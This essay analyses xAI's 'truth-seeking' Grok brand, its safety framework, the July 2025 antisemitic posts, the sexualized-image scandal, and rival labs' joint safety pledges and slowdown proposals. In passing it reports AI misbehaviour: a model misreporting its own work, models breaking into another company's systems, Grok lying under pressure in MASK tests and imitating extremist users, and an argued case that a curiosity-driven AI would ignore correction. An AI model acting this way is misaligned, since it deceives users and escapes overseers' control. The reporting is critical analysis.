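In April 2023, Musk told Tucker Carlson, whose Fox News programme had a conservative audience, that he worried ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct", according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* reports that his alternative, TruthGPT, would try to understand the universe, and that he thought this "might be the best path to safety". Business Report's *Elon Musk says his new AI will prioritise ‘maximum truth-seeking’* (2023) notes that the interview contained no detailed examples of AI being trained to be untruthful.

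Musk also told Carlson that AI could destroy humanity and that he was a "big fan" of regulating it. In March, he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. But he had already registered a company called X.AI on March 9, so he was preparing to compete with the labs he was asking to pause.

The safety claim got more attention when xAI launched that July. In a 90-minute audio chat, Musk said the company's purpose was to "understand the universe" (Dang and Hu, 2023, *Elon Musk says xAI will examine universe, work with Twitter and Tesla*). He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. The company had a safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to The Decoder (2023).

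In November xAI released Grok to a limited number of users and advertised it mostly on the bias claim. xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) promised a "rebellious streak" and answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". When Fortune (2023) asked ChatGPT what it would refuse, its list included questions about political bias and conspiracy theories. Wired's *Elon Musk Announces Grok, a ‘Rebellious’ AI With Few Guardrails* (2023) noted that Musk had been in Britain days earlier, talking about existential risk from AI.

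Those positions are compatible, since preventing catastrophe is a different aim from moderating content. In the same announcement, xAI said it would develop safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use". Musk tested the boundary between the two aims soon afterwards by sharing a screenshot of Grok's instructions for making cocaine, noting that the information was already on the web. That is a reasonable defence for a recipe anyone can look up, but it doesn't apply to harmful things that a model creates for the first time.

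### Would rivals lose by copying Grok?

A company that rejects its industry's habits may be trying what the strategy writer Hamilton Helmer calls counter-positioning. In Helmer's definition, quoted in Morningstar's *Bookworm*, a newcomer adopts a better business model that the established firm does not copy "due to anticipated damage to their existing business". Commoncog's *Counter-Positioning* gives the example of Vanguard, which sold cheap funds that track the stock market. Rival fund managers could have matched Vanguard only by undercutting the fees on their own products.

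Grok's positioning protects xAI only if copying it would damage a rival's existing business. Buteau argues that a start-up has only a head start if rivals can copy it by adding a feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival lab earns 100 a year from business customers and could earn 6 from people who want a ruder chatbot. If copying Grok drove away a tenth of its business customers, the lab would lose 10 to gain 6, so it would leave that market to xAI. But if it offered the rude version as a separate mode and lost only 1% of its business customers, it would come out 5 ahead.

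OpenAI's 2025 plan to let verified adults generate erotica suggests that it expected a separate mode to work. Political neutrality is even easier to copy, because most business customers want it too. Rivals would find it much harder to copy Grok's loosest features, such as generating sexual images. Banks and schools don't want their supplier in the news for that, and Google and Meta depend on advertisers. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, has warned investors that Grok's looser modes could cause "user or advertiser backlash", according to PC Gamer.

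So copying would probably hurt rivals, but Helmer's definition also requires the newcomer's business model to be better, and there is little sign that it is. The AI division of SpaceX, which includes the social network X as well as Grok, had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion more in the first quarter of 2026. Much of the spending went on computing power, so the losses don't show that Grok's manner is unprofitable, but a rival looking at them would see little reason to copy it.

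The merger has also made the strategy riskier for Musk. A start-up with one product can accept a ban in a few countries, but SpaceX sells satellite internet in 164 countries and other markets and needs government permission to do so. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that it was unclear whether regulators angry about Grok could shut out all of SpaceX or only its AI subsidiary.

### The case for a truth-seeking AI

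Musk argues that training an AI to say false things is dangerous and that rival labs do it. He says xAI can instead train an AI that wants to understand the universe, and that such an AI would value humanity. Even if his criticism of other labs is entirely right, xAI's AI is safe only if a truth-seeking model would value people and xAI knows how to make one.

Some evidence supports the worry about training an AI to lie. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to put security flaws in code without telling the user. The model then sometimes produced statements in unrelated conversations that AI should enslave humans. The effect went away when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class. This suggests that training a model to deceive people about one thing can change its behaviour much more widely.

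It is less clear whether rivals train their models to lie. The best example came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and American founding fathers, and Google apologized. But many complaints were about evasion. The Washington Times (2023) described a viral case in which ChatGPT refused to say a racial slur even to prevent a nuclear disaster. The refusal may be silly, but it isn't a lie, and Betley's result gives no reason to think that refusals are dangerous.

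The claim that a truth-seeking AI would value humanity has attracted the most criticism. Musk reasoned that people are interesting, just as "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars". Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, which "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group, lose interest in happy people once it understood them, or decide that simulated humans took fewer resources to study. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, objects that keeping people healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

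A more basic objection is that accurate beliefs don't determine what a system wants. An ambulance driver and a burglar can use the same accurate map of a city. As *maximal curiousity is not useful* explains, the most common reason to want the truth is that it helps with some other goal. A dangerous AI would also want accurate beliefs, and having them would make it more dangerous.

Musk can reply that he wants curiosity to be the AI's goal, not just a means to other goals. This answers the point about maps, but not the one about fruit flies. In late 2025 he added beauty to truth and curiosity as things an AI should care about. An AI that found human life beautiful might well protect it. But Musk had objected to programming morality into AI because someone must choose "whose morality". Someone must also choose whose idea of beauty to use.

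A better argument for honest AI is that developers can catch problems much earlier if a model honestly reports what it has done and plans to do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own work. This argument doesn't depend on humans being interesting, but any lab can train for honesty, so it isn't a reason to prefer xAI.

### Can xAI train one?

Labs shape a model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, but different goals can produce the same rewarded outputs. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by exploring the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could achieve most easily by emptying the solar system. In xAI's defence, every lab has this problem, as Astral Codex Ten concedes.

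But Astral Codex Ten also argues that a mistake would be harder for xAI to correct. Musk could tell an AI that followed orders to be curious and later tell it to stop, but an AI that cared only about curiosity would have no reason to obey him.

Musk may think that nobody will be able to give such orders for long. In August 2026 he reportedly told staff at Cursor, a coding-tool maker SpaceX had just bought, that humans would inevitably lose control of AI and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, finds this senseless because it shouldn't matter who builds an uncontrollable AI. But if control is going to fail, the AI's goals matter a great deal, and someone who trusts his own lab's training would want that lab to finish first. Musk's reported remark is coherent on this reasoning, but the training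 would have to be free of errors. Any other lab that trusted its own methods would have the same reason to race.

### The posts of July 2025

The best public test of xAI's control over Grok came in July 2025. xAI had instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic accusations and called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. xAI removed the instruction and deleted many of the posts.

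Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". On July 12, xAI apologized and blamed a change in the code around the model, not the underlying model itself. The company said the change, which had been live for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions and made Grok imitate the posts it was answering, including extremist ones.

That explanation is plausible, since chatbots often go along with whatever the user seems to want. But a chatbot that copies its users' opinions is not seeking the truth. Musk also wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics by rewriting its instructions and had found that the problem was in the underlying model. He was talking about Grok's general political lean, so this doesn't strictly contradict the company's account of the posts, but it does suggest that xAI could not reliably give Grok the character Musk wanted.

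A similar failure had occurred in May, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them, which let outsiders check part of its conduct.

Shortly after the July posts, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model looked up what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then instructed Grok not to do this. Nobody seems to have intended the behaviour, but it is odd for a model marketed as independent.

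Musk's corrections may have the same effect. In June 2025 Grok posted that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer "objectively false" and said he was working on it. He also planned to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" to remove errors, then retrain the model on the result. Even if Musk is right about most things, a model that he corrects whenever he disagrees with it could learn to agree with him. It would get the same rewards as a model that had learned to find the truth, and Musk would be the person least likely to notice the difference.

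### Which way Grok leans

Several outsiders have measured Grok's politics, using quite different methods. They include the researchers David Rozado and Sean Westwood, the software-testing firm Promptfoo, The New York Times and Anthropic.

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rozado, December 2023 | The Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements | Grok was left-wing and libertarian |
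| Westwood and colleagues, May 2025 | About 10,000 Americans judged answers by 24 models to 30 political questions | xAI's models seemed the most left-leaning after OpenAI's |
| Promptfoo, July 2025 | AI judges scored the models' responses to 2,500 political statements | Grok 4 was left of centre but to the right of most rivals |
| The New York Times, September 2025 | 41 survey questions, repeated under successive versions of Grok's published instructions | By July, answers to more than half had moved right, and answers to about a third had moved left |
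| Anthropic, November 2025 | Paired requests from opposing political sides on 150 topics | Grok 4 was even-handed 96% of the time, against 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 94–95% for two Claude models |

Grok was therefore not especially conservative when xAI started selling it as the alternative to woke AI. Musk said Rozado's chart exaggerated the problem but promised to move Grok closer to neutral. Grok's early left-wing lean weakens his accusation that other labs deliberately trained their models to be left-wing, because xAI got a similar result while trying to avoid it. A more likely cause is the text that all these models learn from.

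The Times study is the most informative about truth-seeking, because it followed one chatbot through several changes. Grok's answers moved right mostly on government and the economy, and left mostly on social issues such as abortion. They changed when xAI edited a few lines of Grok's instructions, rather than when the evidence changed. Some of those edits may have corrected mistakes, but the study shows how easily a company can adjust what its "truth-seeking" AI presents as true.

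Anthropic competes with xAI, wrote the test, and used its own model as the main grader, but it published the method and its own models did not score highest. If its results are right, Grok 4 was about as balanced as its leading rivals by late 2025, so xAI could no longer claim that neutrality set Grok apart. None of these studies covers the versions of Grok released in 2026.

### The image scandal

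xAI gave all Grok users tools for making and editing images in December 2025. Within weeks, people were using them to undress photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok.

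Musk at first treated the trend as a joke. When someone used Grok to put a bikini on a famous picture of the actor Ben Affleck, Musk had it replace Affleck's face with his own and replied "perfect", according to Masnick and Bode, in *Grok stories*. He later warned that people who made illegal content would face consequences, and suggested that the British government, which was threatening action against X, wanted an excuse for censorship. He said that Grok made images only when users asked for them, that it would refuse to make anything illegal, and that xAI would fix the bug if someone tricked it.

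The company has kept to this explanation. In a statement quoted in KSL's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said it had quickly tightened its protections after "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. In July 2026 it sued one of its users.

Virginia and Oregon disputed this account when they sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. Virginia says most major developers designed their products to refuse such requests, while xAI "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and advertised a "spicy mode". It also quotes Grok's published instructions, which included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean a person is underage. Virginia argues that xAI merely made the abuse profitable when it limited image-making to paying users. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI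 over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that New Mexico brought its own case on December 1. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims.

The users who made the images are to blame, but that doesn't clear xAI, because a company that advertises fewer refusals should expect people to ask for what other companies refuse. xAI can't defend itself by objecting to political bias, since a ban on undressing strangers doesn't favour the left or the right. It can't appeal to truth-seeking either, because a fake nude of a real person is deliberately false.

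SpaceX has kept the brand despite the scandal. In March 2026 Musk said that Grok's image tool allowed anything allowed in an R-rated film. But the brand has become expensive. Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, some of which could come from complaints about Grok's images.

### A safety framework beside the counter-brand

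xAI also has a safety framework like those of the labs it criticizes. It published a draft in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for a final version and released one that August. The framework covers malicious use, such as help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI says a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests.

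To assess the risk of loss of control, xAI used an honesty test called MASK, which Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety helped create. Testers first find out what a model treats as true when it isn't under pressure. They then pressure it to say something else, for example by having it act as a company's spokesperson, and count how often it contradicts itself. xAI would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of these cases.

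This is the clearest link between Musk's safety argument and the company's practice. If lying is what makes AI dangerous, it makes sense to measure lying. But the limit is loose for a company that promotes itself as truth-seeking. xAI reported that Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases, which was low enough to pass. Grok 4.1, released that November, also passed, although it lied more often, in 46% to 49% of cases.

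MASK is also a poor test of whether people could lose control of a model, because a model could be honest under this kind of pressure and still be able to copy itself or sabotage its successor. A precise limit on MASK scores is therefore of little use for managing that risk. Still, xAI's framework deserves a little more credit than Zvi Mowshowitz gave it in *AI #132 Part 2*, where he dismissed it as "no good very bad". It sets numerical limits that outsiders can compare with xAI's published results, while Google DeepMind's "acceptable" risk has no such number.

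### The order against "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, two weeks after Grok's antisemitic posts, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking means answering factual questions accurately and being open about uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers may not build in partisan judgments that the user hasn't asked for and can't readily see. Trump named diversity, equity and inclusion policies as an example of such judgments, and cited AI that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

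The government's order uses Musk's favourite phrase but gives xAI less of an advantage than the wording suggests. Guidance from the White House budget office that December lets companies show compliance largely through documents, such as descriptions of a model and its rules of use, so they don't have to prove that a model is neutral, which would be very hard. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems. If Anthropic's test is right, Grok's main rivals could meet the order's requirements as easily as Grok.

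The federal government made deals with xAI as it did with other leading labs. On July 14, 2025, six days after the "MechaHitler" posts, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September the government's purchasing agency agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency for 18 months, after OpenAI and Anthropic had offered their models for a dollar. xAI earns no meaningful revenue at that price, but officials get used to the product.

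The antisemitic posts may have delayed that deal. According to press reports that August, officials dropped xAI from a planned announcement after the posts, and the White House then told them to put Grok back. If so, political support helped xAI more than its record on truth did. The government was still defending xAI the following June. In a lawsuit over pollution from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, the Justice Department argued that shutting off the power would threaten AI work that supports military operations (Bode and Masnick, *Xai stories*).

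### Inside SpaceX

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public in June. xAI had bought X in 2025. Musk was to hold about 82% of the votes after the share sale, so other shareholders cannot make him change Grok's image.

SpaceX gave investors a milder version of the message. It defined truth-seeking as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality" and said it was one reason Grok's answers would be useful to consumers and businesses. This is a claim about reliability, whereas in 2023 Musk had presented truth-seeking as a way to prevent human extinction.

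Meanwhile, xAI was having trouble keeping up with the labs Musk criticized. In March, after several staff departures, he wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*). In July he conceded that Anthropic was ahead, saying "I was clearly wrong" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*).

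SpaceX now does a lot of business with Anthropic, whose safety brand is close to the opposite of Grok's. Under agreements signed in May, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to use SpaceX's computers, though either side can leave with 90 days' notice. In October Musk said that one of his own products, Grok Bot, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, explaining that it would choose "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

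Selling to a competitor is not wrong in itself, but Musk would hardly rent Anthropic computers to train more AI if he believed that training AI to be woke was deadly and that Anthropic was doing it. He may have changed his mind about Anthropic, needed the money, or never meant "deadly" literally. Whatever his reason, he did not turn down the $15 billion a year, which would have been strong evidence that he believed the argument.

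### Whom Musk is talking to

Users of X are the easiest audience to identify, because Grok is part of the site. As of March 2026, about 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features, roughly a fifth of the monthly users of X and Grok combined. The Conversation observed in 2023 that Grok's willingness to answer "spicy" questions had helped it go viral. Shocking answers bring Grok free publicity on a social network, even when they would put off a company choosing software. But many people probably use Grok because it is already on the site, so the usage figure doesn't show that they like its manner.

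The complaint about woke AI also reaches people who distrust the other labs, whether or not they use X. Musk announced TruthGPT on a conservative talk show when conservatives were already posting examples of ChatGPT's refusals. An outcry from journalists or regulators may even make Grok seem more trustworthy to this audience if the argument is about politics, but that is much less likely if it is about sexualized pictures of children.

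Federal buyers became a more important audience after Trump returned to office. In October 2026, when Trump was urging people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Musk announced that the AI unit, by then called SpaceXAI, would become SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). The change was probably aimed at federal buyers. SpaceX has also signed voluntary safety commitments with its rivals, so its message to the government is no longer only about bias.

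xAI talks less about politics when it addresses engineers. Its first Grok announcement included long passages on training systems and research problems, and invited readers to apply for jobs. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026), which draws on accounts from five anonymous insiders, reports that Musk told engineers at the Cursor meeting in August 2026 that xAI had "fallen behind". Judging by those accounts, he appealed mainly to their wish to win. He also gave them a safety argument for hurrying, but it depended on xAI being able to control what its AI wants, which the engineers had reason to doubt after seeing what happened with Grok.

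## Safety commitments that rivals signed together

Even xAI has signed safety pledges alongside the labs that Musk considers too cautious. Signing a pledge doesn't set a lab apart if every other lab signs it too. A lab could still stand out by keeping the pledge better than its rivals, but only if someone outside the company can compare how well they keep it.

### Who signed what

The table covers the main joint pledges from 2023 to 2025.

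| Lab | Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei signed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Altman signed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Its chief technology officer signed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | No |
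| xAI | Not yet launched | No | Yes | Safety chapter only |

Ilya Sutskever signed the extinction statement while he was at OpenAI. He founded Safe Superintelligence a month after the Seoul summit, and the company has no product on sale for the EU code to cover.

The extinction statement was the easiest to sign because it committed its signatories to nothing. Its organizers wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to show how many experts took it seriously. TIME noted that nobody from Meta had signed, and that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had dismissed such warnings. The statement therefore distinguished Meta by its scientists' beliefs about the danger, not by how carefully the company worked. Sceptics suspected that talk of extinction helped the labs by making their products sound more powerful than they were.

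In July 2023, seven companies signed the White House commitments, promising, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on what models can do. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company well behind the frontier could have signed without taking on any obligations. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

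The Seoul commitments are the strongest on paper. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to define when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". They also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme cases. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

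The labs signed the same text, but each chooses its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate". Google DeepMind can therefore promise to keep risk "acceptable" while xAI promises that its models will lie in fewer than half of the cases in one test, and both have done what they agreed to do.

Critics could still cite the text against the companies that signed it. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, predicted at the time that the commitments would help the public judge individual companies. When British lawmakers complained that Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, they could point to a document Google had signed. One of the lawmakers, Lord Browne, warned in TIME of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional.

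The EU code of practice is closer to law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on all companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and signing the code makes it simpler for them to show that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation". This fits Musk's habit of accepting rules meant to prevent catastrophe while resisting most others. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

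Meta's lawyers may have judged that the code would bind it more tightly than the Act alone, so its refusal to sign doesn't prove carelessness. Meta gave up a convenient way to show compliance, but the Act still applies to it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The labs that signed gave up less than it seems, since the Act would have imposed most of the duties anyway.

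### Keeping the same promise unequally

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well companies had kept the eight commitments, which it broke into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

Companies that had made the same promise differed widely in how much evidence they could show of keeping it. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta scored 67%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13%. The average was 53%.

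The scores are much less useful for comparing the leaders. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one indicator, and the two people scoring each company initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments. Companies that made no audio or images could also get all four points for labelling AI-made media, because they had nothing to label.

The study measured what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, but a company with excellent security might prefer not to describe it. The most informative indicator may be sharing information with the government, because letting a government body examine a model is harder to fake than publishing a policy about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

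Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of the uncertainty. The White House did not set up a way to monitor them, and some were so vague that it was unclear what would count as keeping them. For example, Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The public waited two years for academics to make a comparison that the signatories could have made possible from the start.

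### Agreeing to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of the labs signed a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. The statement followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, pointed out that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet.

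The careful wording made it easier for people to sign despite disagreements. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

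The labs differed in the share of their staff who signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduced a count comparing each company's signatories with its staff on LinkedIn.

| Lab | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously missing. The order is what one would expect from the labs' brands, and employees are better placed than outsiders to know how worried to be. But LinkedIn gives only a rough estimate of a company's size, and the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Amodei had also signed, so an Anthropic employee risked little by signing. The count may therefore reflect how free each lab's staff felt to sign as much as how worried they were.

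By 2026, the leaders of rival labs had also begun to agree on outside testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared proposals from Amodei, Hassabis and Altman. All three wanted someone other than the developer to examine the strongest models before release, but they disagreed about who should have the final say. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block releases from the agency's first day. Hassabis preferred a standards body, funded by industry and overseen by the government, that would start with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage.

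These differences matter more than the agreement, because a lab that accepts an agency with an immediate veto risks losing more than one that proposes voluntary reviews, although neither loses anything until a government acts. Other leaders did not share the diagnosis. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to spread "personal superintelligence" widely to protect against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that open models would help defenders.

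In September the leaders went further and called for slower development. Amodei wrote his essay, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and Musk posted, "Dario is right." To see how little such agreement proves, suppose two labs can each race or slow down, with these invented payoffs:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows** | 8 | 2 |
| **Lab races** | 10 | 4 |

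Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why no lab would stop alone. For example, two labs might each get a payoff of 8 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If each lab gets 2 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does, both will race and get 4.

Observers learn little about a lab's motives from its call for everyone to slow down. In the same puzzle, even a lab that cared only about itself would prefer the 8 from a joint slowdown to the 4 from a race, so it would endorse a joint slowdown and keep racing until one began. Observers learn more from what a lab does before its rivals have agreed to anything.

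Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, whether or not anyone else did so. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that within a day Altman promised to match this. The phrase "employee-like access" therefore distinguished Anthropic only briefly. The terms of access are a better guide to how the labs differ, since Transluce's access at OpenAI is narrower than what Amodei promised.

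ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also describes Amodei's attempt to say what a slowdown would involve. He set out several levels of international agreement, starting with a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." That is plausible if the limit applies to everyone and can be verified, but much less so if a rival can secretly ignore it.

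### When a safety pact looks like a cartel

The payoffs above could equally describe two companies that agree to stop improving their products to save money on research. The companies would benefit at their customers' expense, which is why agreements between competitors face close scrutiny under antitrust law. Good intentions don't necessarily make an agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Competitors can often legally set technical safety standards together, but a limit on how fast they improve their products is much closer to what the law forbids.

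In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the kind of coordinated pause Anthropic had raised. Amodei's September essay asked the US government for a narrow waiver so labs could hold certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

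Altman's and Amodei's positions are more compatible than they sound. A lab can give evaluators access, delay a model or strengthen its security without asking a competitor, so Altman is right that it needs no waiver to do so. Amodei wanted permission for labs to agree on limits, which they can only do together. Even if such talks are legal, cautious lawyers could block them for fear of a lawsuit.

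In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is understandable, because the largest labs would benefit from almost any rule that let them coordinate and left smaller competitors out. Amodei thought government mediation would help, but according to Constantin, he wrote that governments need only permit the talks. A waiver would be harder to abuse if officials attended the talks and published what the companies agreed. It would still solve only part of the problem, because the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

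Within a week, on September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged slowdown as a potential harm to paying subscribers. A public call for a slowdown does not by itself prove that the companies made an agreement.

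The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. They cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

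A natural defence against the lawsuit is that the labs' leaders expressed opinions and nobody promised to do anything, which is also how a sceptic would dismiss their calls for a slowdown. Binding commitments to slow down would have made those calls much better evidence of sincerity, but also much more dangerous in court. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models later that month, which supports the defence more than it supports their image as careful about safety. The lawsuit also gives labs a reason to keep future commitments vague or make them separately.

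### Comparing the brands with the grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, organized the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Its *AI Safety Index* tries to compare labs directly by grading them in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

For the December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire it sent to the companies. Eight outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

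| Lab | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The ranking broadly matches the labs' public images. Anthropic, which talks most about safety, came first each time, and xAI came well below the three labs that present themselves as careful. But by December 2025 the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI had shrunk to less than a letter grade, which is smaller than the difference in their reputations. xAI did no worse than Meta, even though Meta had not campaigned against cautious AI in a comparable way.

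The grades for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans, are more damaging to all the brands. No company got better than a D. Anthropic's brand depends heavily on taking this danger seriously, and the graders thought the company had no adequate plan for it. Anthropic might answer that nobody has one. That is probably true and a reason to excuse the grade, but it is also a reason to doubt the promise.

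Google DeepMind objected in July 2025 that the assessment did not capture all of its safety work. This is a reasonable complaint about any index that relies on what companies disclose, including Wang and colleagues' study, though Google could partly fix the problem by publishing more. When Reuters asked xAI about the December grades, xAI replied "Legacy media lies," which appeared to be an automatic response.

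The graders may also be biased. The institute has strong views about AI, and Russell signed its 2023 letter, so they might favor labs that share those views. But personal connections don't seem to have secured good grades, since Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015 and his company still got a D. Wang and colleagues, who used a different method, also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in their top three. The agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because both projects reward companies for publishing documents.

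The institute did not grade Safe Superintelligence, one of the most distinctive brands, and would have had almost nothing to read about it. The 2025 grades are also a poor guide to how the labs compare a year later, because they came before Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy, OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems and people used Grok to undress strangers in images.

### Will audits replace the slogans?

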